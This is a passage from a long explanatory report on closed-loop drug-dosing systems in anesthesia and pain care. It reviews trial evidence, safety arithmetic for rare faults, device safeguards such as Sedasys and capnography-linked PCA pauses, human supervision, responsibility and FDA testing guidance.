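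Recovering a minute or two faster matters little to a patient. The gain in time on target is more substantial, but it varies widely between trials. The first two rows below come from a review by Lichoń, Kuna and colleagues (2026), *Application of Machine Learning Algorithms in Automatic Anesthetic Drug Delivery Systems*. The others come from two multicenter randomized trials, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* and *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*.

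| Trial | Time on target with a loop | Time on target with manual control | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicenter study in India | 81.4% | 55.3% | 26.1 |
| Randomized trial cited in the same review | 75.2% | 59.5% | 15.7 |
| Children aged one to six | 79.9% | 73.6% | 6.3 |
| Propofol pump with computed drug concentrations | 84.1% | 79.9% | 4.2 |

The loops' results range from 75% to 84%, and the clinicians' from 55% to 80%. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the patients and operations differed. Still, the size of the machine's advantage seems to depend mostly on how well the clinicians did.

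There is much less evidence on opioids. The Lille loop did not keep its nociception index in range for longer than the anesthetists did, and other loops that dose remifentanil use the BIS instead.

### A trial that tested patients' thinking

Time on target matters if it improves patient outcomes. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, tested this by randomizing 90 patients aged 60 or over at a hospital in Brussels. Three separate engineered controllers managed anesthesia, intravenous fluids and ventilation in one group, while anesthesiologists managed all three by hand in the other.

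The anesthesia controller used PID control to set both propofol and remifentanil doses from the BIS. It was designed on the assumption that painful stimuli cause changes in BIS during surgery. It changed only the remifentanil dose for small BIS deviations and both doses for larger ones.

The main outcome was a 30-point test of memory, attention, language and other abilities. One week after surgery, the median change was −1 point in the manual group and 0 in the automated group (p = 0.033). The difference was still there after three months.

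This result is fragile. The groups' scores differed slightly before surgery, and when Joosten and colleagues adjusted for that, the difference at one week was 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.6. The median score was 27 in both groups before surgery, after one week and after three months. More detailed tests of memory and self-control showed no difference, nor did questionnaires on recovery and quality of life. The trial was also registered with a different main outcome, the proportion of patients with cognitive dysfunction. Joosten and colleagues concede that a one-point change is probably undetectable in daily life.

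Even if the benefit was real, automated drug dosing may not have caused it, because the groups differed in other ways. The automated group also had automated fluids and ventilation. Three of the investigators treated all of its patients, while colleagues outside the study treated the manual group. Every patient in the automated group had a line in an artery to measure blood flow, but anesthesiologists in the manual group could choose not to use one.

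The proposed explanation is that deep anesthesia harms the brain and the loop prevents anesthesia from becoming too deep. Patients who spent longer with a BIS below 40 lost more points, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Pooled trials that compared light with deep anesthesia directly have not found fewer deaths with light anesthesia, and their results on delirium and later cognition are inconclusive.

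The automated group had better control of one signal and received less propofol, but it also received more remifentanil, an opioid. These patients didn't need more opioid afterwards.

### Why controllers stay closer to the target

The simplest reason for the difference is that closed-loop systems adjust the dose more often than clinicians do. Lichoń and colleagues cite a trial in which the closed-loop system made 31.6 changes an hour, or about one every two minutes, while the clinician made 6.8, or about one every nine. A deviation that begins just after a manual change may therefore last much longer.

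Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia*, add that people become less vigilant during repetitive work. A controller applies the same rule in the fourth hour of an operation as in the first. An anesthesiologist also has to manage bleeding, talk to the surgeon and prepare for the next stage, and may reasonably ignore a BIS of 38 for a few minutes.

Steadier control can also reduce the safety margin needed. Anesthesiologists tend to err on the deep side to keep patients from waking during surgery. Suppose a patient's BIS follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the anesthesiologist wants it above 60 no more than 2.5% of the time. The average then has to be about 40. If a controller halves the standard deviation, the average can be about 50 with the same risk. This fits the pooled finding that automated control reduces deep anesthesia without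 increasing light anesthesia. In the trial in young children, the loop instead cut the median time spent too light from 10.1% to 5.3%.

None of these reasons requires machine learning. Lichoń and colleagues credit it with greater stability, but many of the best-tested anesthesia loops use PID or other engineered rules. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* is also enthusiastic about learned systems but calls for prospective multicenter trials and tests on more varied patients.

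### Why the scores can flatter the machine

A trial that measures time in the target BIS range judges the controller by the same signal it controls, so a controller that changes the dose in response to electrical interference can still score well. An anesthesiologist who recognizes the interference and leaves the dose alone makes a better decision but gets a worse score. The same happens when the anesthesiologist deliberately lets the BIS rise above 60 because the patient's blood pressure is falling.

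Some trials found that closed loops used more propofol than clinicians did. Lichoń and colleagues think this may be because clinicians sometimes keep patients more lightly anesthetized than the protocol specifies, intentionally or not, while the controller keeps giving the drug until the BIS reaches its target. Their review treats the extra drug as justified by better control, but that is true only if the target is right for the patient.

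Clinicians may also contribute to an automated system's measured performance. In the Brussels trial, anesthesiologists overrode the loop's upper limit on propofol in 9 patients and on remifentanil in 13, to keep the BIS in range. Human judgment therefore affected the results of at least 13 of the 45 patients in the automated group. Zaouter and colleagues describe an earlier loop for sedation during colonoscopy that held its target 75% of the time, but only after staff had reached the target by hand.

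Clinicians who change the dose seven times an hour may do worse than a closed-loop system because they adjust it less often, not because they choose worse doses. A trial could separate these explanations by prompting the manual group every two minutes or by adding a second anesthesiologist whose only task is dosing. Hospitals couldn't afford the second anesthesiologist, so ordinary care is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a closed-loop system. But that comparison doesn't show that the algorithm chooses better doses than an attentive expert.

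Many of the researchers also have an interest in the result. Members of the Brussels team held stakes in companies that develop closed-loop technology, although those companies did not fund the trial. Anesthesiologists can't be blinded to whether they or the system is controlling the dose, so those who built or promoted a system may give extra attention to the patients it treats.

### How many patients it takes to rule out rare harm

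The most serious failures are too rare for these trials to measure. If a fault affects each patient independently with probability p, the chance that it affects none of n patients is (1 − p)^n. If no patient in a trial is affected, researchers can rule out a value of p with 95% confidence when this chance is below 5%.

For the 26 trouble-free operations in the Lille trial, solving (1 − p)^26 = 0.05 gives p = 0.109, the upper limit of 11% mentioned earlier. For larger groups, dividing 3 by the number of event-free patients approximates this limit. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients if none has an event, or about 4,700 if one does.

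Joosten and colleagues saw no adverse events from their closed-loop systems in 45 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even the 17 trials in the newest meta-analysis are too small to rule out rare serious faults. If half of their 1,898 patients had a closed-loop system and none had a serious fault, the upper limit on the fault rate would be about 1 in 320. That limit would be an average over different devices, so it wouldn't show that any particular device was that safe.

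Proving that a closed-loop system is safer than clinicians takes far more patients than ruling out a high fault rate. Suppose serious dosing harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients under manual control and the system would halve that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to run such a trial for each pump, and a software update could change the fault rate before the trial finished.

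The arithmetic is also valid only if later patients resemble those in the trial. The Brussels trial excluded people with pacemakers, irregular heart rhythms, severe kidney disease or a history of stroke. Three thousand uneventful operations on patients without these conditions would provide little evidence about a fault that occurs only in people who have them.

### What clinicians get wrong

Manual dosing also has a substantial error rate. In *Evaluation of Perioperative Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), Nanji and colleagues observed 277 operations at a US teaching hospital and recorded 153 medication errors among 3,671 drug administrations, or more than one error for every two operations. A third of the errors led to an observed adverse drug event. These figures are a decade old and come from one hospital, but direct observation catches mistakes that nobody would have reported.

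A dosing loop would prevent only some of these errors. Mislabeled syringes were among the common mistakes, and a controller connected to the wrong drug would keep delivering it. But a loop might reduce slow or poorly judged adjustments. Lichoń and colleagues cite a study of major abdominal and chest surgery in which patients had an average of 5.7 episodes of low blood pressure under manual control and 2.1 with a loop. Not every episode is an error, since bleeding also lowers blood pressure, but a gap this large would be important if larger trials confirmed it.

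For cases in old records, the original AI Clinician recommended dangerous decisions almost as often as clinicians made them.

Clinicians and closed-loop systems can be compared fairly only if their safety is measured in the same unit. An error rate per injection can't be compared with a fault rate per operation, and a system that changes the dose 32 times an hour makes far more decisions than a person. The most useful figure would be the number of patients harmed per 1,000 operations, including harm from mistakes staff make while using the system. The anesthesia trials are too small to provide it.

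### One fault in every pump

Clinicians' errors are partly independent. One anesthesiologist may misread a syringe and another may misjudge a dose, and a colleague with different habits may catch either mistake. Copies of the same software make the same mistake under the same conditions, so a second copy can't check the first.

Automated dosing can make it more likely that many patients are harmed at once, without raising the average number harmed. In a hypothetical 100,000 operations a year, manual dosing seriously harms an average of 100 patients, and because the errors are independent, the total stays between about 80 and 120 in most years. A closed loop has a 5% chance each year of a software defect that harms 1,000 patients before anyone finds it, and otherwise harms no one. The loop's average is 50 patients a year, half the clinicians' rate. It looks perfect in most years, but in a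 year with a defect it harms about ten times as many patients as manual dosing would.

The false blockage alarms in Tandem's Mobi insulin pumps show that the same kind of fault can affect many users. An early safety record is therefore weaker evidence for a closed-loop system than for a group of clinicians. Treating 3,000 patients tests the software in 3,000 bodies, but it may reveal no more than treating one patient would about a defect that depends on a rare setting or the next update.

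Clinicians share errors, as devices running the same software do, because they train from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Keeping patients too deeply anesthetized may be one of those errors. Once someone finds a fault in shared software, the manufacturer can correct every device. Teaching thousands of anesthesiologists to change a habit is slower, and some of them won't change.

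### Which standard should apply

One view is that hospitals should use whichever method harms fewer patients on average, even if the machine sometimes fails in ways a person wouldn't. A patient injured by a tired anesthesiologist is no better off than one injured by a software defect. In the example above, for each year hospitals waited for a flawless machine, an average of 50 more patients would be harmed than if they used the loop.

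The argument is sound if the loop is better on average. The anesthesia evidence suggests that the loop keeps anesthesia steadier and slightly speeds recovery, but doesn't establish that it causes less harm to patients. In the best-known trial of a patient outcome, the result disappeared after adjustment. The case is stronger for insulin, where closed loops improved average glucose over months in trials, and the alternative is a person making dosing decisions day and night for life.

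The opposing view is that automated systems should be held to a higher standard than clinicians because their failures can be novel, correlated or unexplained. Staff may not recognize a novel failure. An anesthesiologist knows what a colleague's overdose looks like, but may not realize that a controller is responding to interference. Correlated failures can overwhelm the staff who would normally step in. If ten pumps on a ward fail at once, there may not be enough nurses to respond.

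The objection to unexplained failures applies only weakly to the PID controllers and other written rules used in many of these trials, and much less than it does to a neural network trained on hospital records.

These concerns justify requiring stronger evidence before many patients depend on one piece of software, because a small trial can miss a fault shared by all the pumps, and a missed fault can harm more patients as more pumps are used. They don't justify accepting more harm from people than from machines, because 50 patients injured in a year count the same under either method.

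By that standard, a hospital could reasonably use an engineered propofol loop with an anesthesiologist beside the patient. There is good evidence that the loop gives steadier control, its rules can be inspected, and someone can take over within seconds. An opioid pump that doses awake patients on a ward from a predicted pain score fails even the more lenient test, because no trial shows that such pumps do better than nurses on average.

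## Safeguards in the device and supervision by people

Better dosing rules can make overdoses rarer but can't eliminate them. Sensors fail, some patients respond in ways nobody anticipated, and software can contain defects that small trials miss. In a closed loop nobody reviews each dose, so a wrong one reaches the patient unless something else stops it. Some harms also happen too fast to correct afterwards, such as the permanent brain damage a patient can suffer within minutes of stopping breathing. A closed loop for a dangerous drug therefore needs safeguards separate from the dosing rule.

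A safeguard's task is often simpler than the controller's. It is hard to work out how much morphine will relieve a particular person's pain, but much easier to detect that the person is taking only five breaths a minute. A monitor that detects this can stop the pump without calculating the right dose.

### Checks on the readings

A plausibility check tests each reading before the controller uses it. Simple ones reject values that are impossible, change faster than the body can, or stay suspiciously constant. A device can also compare two sensors. An electrocardiogram and a pulse oximeter both measure heart rate, so if one shows 80 beats a minute and the other 40, at least one is wrong, and the oximeter's oxygen reading is also less trustworthy.

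These checks catch loose probes and electrical interference, but they miss errors that produce normal-looking readings. A glucose sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too high will pass all of them if its readings rise and fall at a normal rate.

A check can also reject a correct reading. If oxygen saturation falls from 97% to 70% within two minutes, the probe may have slipped or the patient may have stopped breathing. A controller that discards the low value and uses the last good one would keep giving the opioid in either case. An opioid pump should pause when a reading is doubtful, as the Singapore pump does when readings are missing.

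### Limits on dose and rate

A hard limit blocks any dose above a fixed amount, whatever the controller computes. It works even when nobody knows the cause of the error, so it protects well against a learned policy that recommends an extreme dose for an unfamiliar patient. Engineers can test it separately from the controller because it only compares two numbers.

Many hospital pumps already compare the dose a nurse programs with limits the hospital has set. In *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016) wrote that experts widely recommended these "smart pumps" although little was known about their effect on safety. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026), by an expert panel, credits the pumps with reducing medication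 errors but reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected them to patients' electronic records. Without that connection, a pump can't tighten its limit for a patient whose record shows kidney failure or a second sedative.

A dose limit also allows every dose below it, and a dose that is safe for most adults may stop a frail patient's breathing. A limit low enough to protect the frailest patient would leave many others in pain.

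Doses that each stay within their own limit can add up to a dangerous total. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes several limits on Sedasys, a machine that gave the sedative propofol during endoscopies. The infusion could start at no more than 75 µg/kg/min. For brief discomfort, a clinician could press a button to give an extra 0.25 mg/kg, then had to wait 90 seconds before giving another. Pressing the button every 90 seconds would add about 167 µg/kg/min to the infusion, more than twice the highest starting rate. Each limit is reasonable, but the patient's breathing depends on the total, so a pump also needs a limit on the total dose over several minutes.

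*Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) describes the Open PCA Pump, a public design for a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump that delivers opioids. The pump can deliver the drug in four ways, including a slow background flow and doses requested by the patient or a clinician. Some of its alarms come from software logic that guards against an overdose, but most respond to hardware failures or to physical problems that sensors detect.

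Programmed limits also depend on the pump's power supply. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) analyzed a mathematical model of a PCA pump that was required to give no drug after a power failure. The model met this requirement even if the nurse changed the settings before treatment or switched the pump off too early, but not if someone unexpectedly unplugged the pump, because the battery could then run out and the pump could no longer keep track of the dose.

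### Letting the machine reduce the dose but not increase it

Designers can also let a machine lower a dose but let only a person raise it, so a false signal can't start a runaway infusion. However, the machine then can't help a patient who needs more of the drug. The rule also suits only drugs that are safer to stop than to continue, and insulin and blood-pressure drugs often aren't.

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate healthy adults with propofol for a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy without an anesthesia provider in the room. The doctor entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the doctor's rate. After that, it could reduce or stop the propofol, but only the doctor could increase it.

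The machine also checked whether the patient was still responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply. The patient's responses determined how far the doctor could raise the rate. Like the button on a PCA pump, this check relied on the fact that a heavily sedated person stops responding.

| What Sedasys detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow to 8 liters a minute |
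| Early warning of falling oxygen (92%) or slow breathing | Suspended the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the readings recovered |
| Oxygen saturation of 88% or less | Raised the oxygen flow to 12 liters a minute |
| Alarm for dangerously low oxygen or for breathing that had stopped | Stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |
| Alarm for abnormal blood pressure or heart rate | Alerted the doctor but left the propofol running |

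The lack of an automatic response in the last row was deliberate. FDA explains that low blood pressure during an endoscopy may be a reflex for which reducing propofol isn't the right treatment, so the doctor had to assess the patient. The Lille remifentanil loop, by contrast, cuts the opioid when blood pressure falls. Each rule can be right for its setting, since an automatic response to a reading makes sense only if the drug is the likely cause of that reading.

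Clinicians could bypass part of the protection by giving an extra dose while the alarm for stopped breathing was sounding. The machine warned them against it but did not block the dose.

#### What the trials showed

Before the main trial, Ethicon tested Sedasys on 96 patients with an anesthesiologist present. The monitor recorded 73 episodes of stopped breathing in 37 patients, but only eight episodes of low oxygen in five patients. Most of the pauses in breathing therefore did not lead to low oxygen, perhaps because the machine cut the drug in time, the patients resumed breathing by themselves, or the extra oxygen kept their saturation up. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations.

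The main trial randomized 1,000 patients at eight centers. Half received propofol from Sedasys, and half received the usual care, midazolam and an opioid given by hand by a nurse. The primary measure combined how often, how far and for how long oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Patients in the Sedasys group had fewer and less serious drops, according to *Pivotal Study Shows Physician/Nurse Teams Using SEDASYS(TM) System Reduced Risk*, a company press release carried by Medindia. Doctors were also more satisfied with the sedation, according to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA grants premarket approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System*.

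The trial is good evidence for the whole package but not for the automatic stops alone, because the two groups received different drugs. Sedasys also raised the oxygen flow to 8 liters a minute at the first sign of trouble, while the trial required only 2 liters or more in the comparison group. Extra oxygen can mask slow breathing, so it could have improved the result by itself. The trial excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnea or a body mass index of 35 or more, whose breathing is more likely to fail under sedation.

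#### Why Ethicon withdrew it

FDA's advisory panel supported approval of Sedasys, a computer-assisted sedation system, only if the label required a three-person team during use (The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*). Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. The company told a trade magazine that it was concentrating on higher-growth products (Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). In *Case study*, NCSES, a US government statistics agency, blamed the withdrawal on a lack of demand, and cited opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small number of routine procedures that Sedasys could be used for.

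The review *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* adds that the safeguards made the machine unattractive. It could only lighten sedation, it was too slow for a busy endoscopy schedule, and it was approved for nothing deeper than moderate sedation. In the early studies, the average procedure lasted less than seven minutes, and a doctor who had raised the rate had to wait three minutes before raising it again, so uncomfortable patients could have gone through much of the procedure before the dose was right.

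Sedasys also had a fault that its dosing safeguards could not have detected. Some users cleaned it with methods that weren't in the instructions, which degraded the plastic of the control unit. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists the resulting May 2015 recall in the FDA's most serious class.

### A breathing monitor that can stop an opioid pump

Some hospital PCA pumps have a similar safeguard. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each exhaled breath through a tube at the nose, so it can count breaths directly instead of waiting for oxygen saturation to fall. The Alaris pump system sounds an alarm and pauses the opioid if the capnograph or an attached oximeter gives a reading outside set limits.

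The pause is meant to catch dangers that correct programming can't prevent. Alaris training material for nurses lists a relative pressing the button, undiagnosed sleep apnea, and complex or high-dose treatment. The pause works only if the hospital has set default limits, which staff can change at the bedside, and a monitoring module is active on the same unit; without the module, the unit works as an ordinary PCA pump.

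In the examples in BD's *Alaris PCA Pause Protocol tip sheet* (2020), the low-rate alarm is set at seven breaths a minute and the pump pauses at six or five. A healthy adult takes at least 12, so these settings avoid many false stops, but the alarm and the pause come late. BD, the manufacturer, also warns that patient conditions and surroundings can affect the readings, that the capnograph isn't an apnea monitor, and that staff should use it only to supplement their own assessment.

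#### Evidence from hospitals

The best-known account comes from St. Joseph's/Candler, a US hospital system that began a six-month test of the monitors in June 2004. According to the APSF Newsletter (2012), published by a patient-safety foundation, staff found it hard to predict which patients were at high risk. Capnography rather than oximetry gave the first sign that an opioid was suppressing breathing. The hospitals then required a capnograph with every PCA pump.

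The hospitals later estimated that respiratory monitoring had averted at least 35 harmful PCA events, and that the wider changes to their pumps had averted 450 of the most dangerous medication errors. *Case Study in How to Eliminate Adverse Events, Improve Patient Safety* (2012), published by the advocacy group PPAHS, also repeats the hospitals' estimate of $4 million in avoided expenses. The estimates had no control group and relied on someone's judgment that each averted event would otherwise have happened. Some of those patients would probably have recovered even if the pump had not paused.

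Doctors who treat children disagree about capnography. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* supports monitoring with both a capnograph and an oximeter, and cites a study of 201 children in recovery rooms in which capnography led staff to respond more effectively. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* considers capnography largely impractical for children after surgery. The recommendations found no randomized trials of how much monitoring children on patient-controlled analgesia need, and no trials linking the level of monitoring to serious harm. The case for the interlock therefore rests mainly on physiology and uncontrolled experience.

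### Why two safeguards can fail together

A monitor's value depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the controller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed loop overdoses 1 in 1,000 patients and a separate monitor misses 5% of overdoses. Out of 100,000 patients, 100 get an overdose, and the monitor misses five of those overdoses.

Now suppose that a fifth of the overdoses come from a faulty sensor that the controller and the monitor share. The monitor misses all 20 of these, because the false reading that caused the overdose also looks safe to the monitor. It misses 5% of the other 80, or four. The total is 24 in 100,000, nearly five times as many. In general,

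harm that gets through = overdose rate × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where s is the share of overdoses with a shared cause and m is the fraction of the rest that the monitor misses. Reducing m from 5% to 1% would lower the total only from 24 to about 21, and even a perfect monitor would leave 20. Halving s would lower it to between 14 and 15. Giving the monitor its own sensor is therefore worth more here than making the monitor more accurate.

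The Singapore pump gets oxygen saturation and heart rate from one finger probe, so a loose probe can spoil both readings. Two parts of a device may also share a battery, or the same programmer may have made the same mistake in each.

A second sensor that measures the same variable doesn't help if the controller has the wrong goal. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen in range while causing long-term lung damage. Another oximeter would only confirm that oxygen was in range. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to measure something the controller isn't trying to optimize, such as airway pressure.

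### When the model is unsure or keeps learning

A learned controller can also hand control back when its confidence is low. This helps with patients unlike those in its training data, provided its confidence falls for them. It fails when the controller is wrong but its confidence stays high.

*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes such a design for digital therapeutics, which are programs that deliver treatment such as exercises for depression. One module predicts how the patient will respond to each option and how certain the prediction is. A separate planner removes any option that breaks rules written by medical experts, then picks the best of the rest. If confidence falls below a set level, the software switches to the lowest-risk option and asks a clinician to review the patient.

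Rim tested the design on 100 simulated patients with depression over 56 days. The design never broke a safety limit, while an unconstrained alternative caused simulated adverse events in more than half the runs. This mainly confirms that the code enforced its rules, since the simulation, the limits and the alternative all came from the same study. A drug pump is harder to design because the lowest-risk option may not be obvious, as with insulin.

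Frequent handovers would overwhelm the staff. If a controller makes 288 decisions a day and hands over the 2% in which it has low confidence, staff would receive about six handovers a day from each pump. A ward with 20 such pumps would have one every 12 or 13 minutes on average, day and night. Challen and colleagues call this problem "unscalable oversight" and give the example of an insulin pump that works only if the user reports every detail of every meal.

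Developers can freeze a learned model before use, so it stops changing. The same inputs then always give the same dose, and earlier safety tests still apply. Freezing also rules out experiments on patients. But a frozen model can't adapt when patients or treatments change.

Bounded learning is a compromise that lets the model adjust its doses only within limits. The limits have to apply to the total change as well as to each step. A controller allowed to raise its doses by 10% a week could raise them to 2.6 times the original level in ten weeks without breaking the weekly rule. Rim recommends making updates offline, so that an untested change doesn't reach a patient in the middle of treatment.

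### The supervisor as a safeguard that can fail

Most closed loops also rely on a person. In anesthesia, for example, the doctor chooses the target and watches the patient while the controller makes the frequent adjustments (*Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019)). This person can't be relied on to catch everything the machine misses, because people also miss things and automation can make them miss more.

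The best-known problem is complacency, in which people check a machine less carefully because it is usually reliable. Challen and colleagues also describe automation bias, in which clinicians accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict it. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. That trust is risky in a closed loop, because the most dangerous sensor faults produce normal readings.

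A supervisor who depends on the machine's own display adds very little protection. In the layering example, 24 dangerous doses get past the monitor, 20 of them because of a false sensor reading. Suppose a nurse who examines the patient catches half of the 24, leaving 12. If she only looks at the screen, she will miss those 20 and catch half of the other four, leaving 22.

Nurses usually check PCA patients at intervals, but these checks can miss slow breathing. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the visit itself rouses the patient. Breathing speeds up for a moment, so the nurse may record a normal rate and leave. The patient then falls asleep again and breathing slows.

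Skills also fade without practice. An anesthesiologist who used to adjust 500 infusions a year by hand might adjust only ten once a controller handles the other 490. Those ten would probably be the hardest cases, which the controller couldn't manage. A hospital could maintain these skills by having staff dose some routine cases by hand or practice in a simulator, but both take time that automation was supposed to save.

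Supervisors can also lose track of how the patient is doing. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a closed loop keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug that raises it. The pressure on the screen looks fine until the pump reaches its maximum dose, then collapses. An anesthesiologist raising the dose by hand would have wondered why the patient needed so much. The display should show how the dose is changing, and an unusual rise should trigger an alarm even when the controlled signal is on target.

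### How an autonomous pump hands over to a person

Researchers at the University of York studied these problems for highly automated infusion pumps in intensive care. Many patients there can't operate a PCA button, so they can't act as a check on their own dose. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* notes that the button requires cooperation that a patient on a ventilator may be unable to give.

The project examined four scenarios with different levels of automation. Its 26 interviews covered how people saw the risks of an autonomous pump, handover between the pump and staff, and the investigation of accidents. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* also lists three methods the researchers used to find hazards. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how ordinary work varies and how small variations can combine into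 an accident. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach breaks a task into steps and asks what a person could get wrong at each one. The third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach to the safety of health software.

The project examined when and how the pump should hand over control, to whom, and with what information. If an opioid pump detects that a patient's breathing is slowing, and a nurse usually needs four minutes to reach the bed, the alarm has to sound at least four minutes before the patient is in serious danger. It should go to someone who is free, with a second person to call if nobody answers. The nurse needs to know what the pump gave over the last few hours and how much of the drug may still be acting, because breathing can keep getting worse after the pump stops. The pump should stay paused until the nurse confirms that she has taken over, so that it is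 clear which of them is in control.

The project made six recommendations. Developers should design for handover and for staff who perform unevenly, and should consider how the pump affects the relationship between patients and clinicians. Hospitals should train clinicians to keep their core skills and consider creating specialist AI roles. Anyone analyzing hazards should study the whole course of care, not just the pump. Regulators should promote existing good practice and coordinate their rules. They are sensible recommendations, but they come from interviews and hazard analysis, and the project didn't test whether following them reduces harm.

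### What caution costs patients

Safeguards can also do harm. A pump that stops too readily leaves patients in pain, and nurses who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. The false blockage alarms in insulin pumps show that a protective stop can injure people. Delaying the technology can do harm as well. Howard Grundy, a patient's relative who took part in the York project, wrote that there is "a real and vital need for this technology" in intensive care.

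False stops are common because serious breathing problems are rare. The review of PCA in children puts the rate of opioid-induced respiratory depression at 2.3%. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 such patients, catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly pauses the pump in 20% of the other patients (the last two figures are invented). It would pause the pump correctly in about 22 patients and wrongly in about 195, so only about one in ten of the paused patients would have respiratory depression.

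The monitor can still be worth using despite its false alarms, because failing to stop the opioid in time does far more harm than a short, needless pause. If a needless pause has a harm of 1 and failing to stop in time has a harm of 200, the 195 false pauses cause 195 units of harm and the 22 correct ones prevent 4,400. With these values, the pump should pause whenever the probability of danger is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

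If each false pause instead lasts until a nurse comes, the patient may lie in pain for hours. If that raises the harm of each false pause to 20, the total harm from false pauses is 3,900, almost as much as the correct ones prevent. The threshold is then 20/220, or 9%. A hospital can therefore reduce the harm from false pauses by shortening them, without waiting for a more accurate monitor.

The Singapore pump partly does this by resuming on its own after a brief dip in oxygen, but its emergency stops last until a clinician comes.

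Pausing the drug only when both signals are abnormal would also reduce false stops, but it could remove most of the protection. Sng and colleagues report that 11 patients had a pause for low oxygen while their heart rate was above its lower limit, and six had a pause for a slow heart rate while their oxygen was normal. This rule would have prevented all of these pauses. Yet two patients in the study had oxygen saturation below 90% for more than a minute, which is a good reason to stop an opioid whatever the heart rate.

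### Who is responsible when nobody approved the dose

In ordinary care, the clinician who orders a dose is responsible for it. With a closed loop, nobody approves individual doses, but people made all the decisions that allowed them. Engineers chose the control rule and its limits. The hospital bought the device, set the alarm thresholds and decided how many nurses would be on duty. A clinician judged the patient suitable and chose the target.

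A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm with the information and time they had. The manufacturer is mainly responsible if a software defect makes the pump exceed its dose limit, and the hospital is mainly responsible if it sets the breathing threshold too low for all patients. A nurse who switches off the pause because the alarm is annoying shares the blame, although the hospital may have given her more alarms than anyone could answer.

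By this test, naming a supervisor isn't enough. A nurse who receives a request every 12 minutes from 20 pumps can't investigate each one properly. If she misses the one that matters, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed her job. A manufacturer's warning that staff must not rely on a monitor is also inadequate if the hospital bought the monitor because it had too few staff to watch patients. It's also possible that no one takes responsibility. Challen and colleagues suggest that clinicians who trust a system may hand it responsibility for the decision, while the manufacturer assumes that the clinician is checking.

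Developers who let a learned policy control a pump are responsible for that decision, even if they couldn't have predicted a particular dose. Blaming them for the dose itself can seem unfair, because nobody wrote the rule that produced it and the developers may be unable to explain it. They could still have added a hard limit or an independent monitor. The law also imposes duties of oversight, which don't always follow this distinction between the decision and the dose.

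Investigators can apply the test only if they can reconstruct what happened, so the device should record the readings it received, the doses it gave, the limits in force, every alarm, and who changed a setting or overrode a stop. Without this record, the nurse on duty is the easiest person to blame, because people remember only the nurse's decision.

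## Testing, approval and monitoring after sale

A hospital that buys a closed-loop pump can't easily check the pump's control rule or find out what the pump does when a sensor fails. The hospital relies on the manufacturer's tests and on a regulator's review of them. In the United States the regulator is FDA, and its main advice on these devices is the September 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control. The guidance isn't binding. FDA says that "should" means a recommendation, and that a manufacturer may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law.

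Some advisory software needs no FDA review. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that it doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns. A model that reads heart signals to predict pain would probably not meet that criterion, even if it only paged a nurse.

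### What FDA asks manufacturers to test

A closed-loop system may need a more accurate sensor than a bedside monitor does. FDA asks manufacturers to measure the sensor's accuracy over its whole range of readings, its delay and its drift, and to explain what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing. Manufacturers should also test the pump over periods no longer than the time between the controller's decisions. A pump that delivers the right hourly total in uneven bursts may suit a nurse who changes the rate every hour, but a controller that updates every minute would respond to the effects of each burst.

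The manufacturer should specify how quickly the controller reaches its target, how far it overshoots and how close to the target it settles. Tests should then show that the controller meets those figures in patients who respond unusually strongly or weakly to the drug, and when something else disturbs the patient. FDA also wants designers to consider a drug's effects on functions the loop doesn't control, and gives the example of opioids slowing breathing. A test of a loop that gives opioids for pain would therefore be incomplete if it reported only the nociception index.

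Two loops can also interfere with each other. A drug that deepens anesthesia may lower blood pressure, so a second loop that controls blood pressure will respond to the first loop's doses. FDA asks manufacturers to study such interactions when patients may be on both loops.

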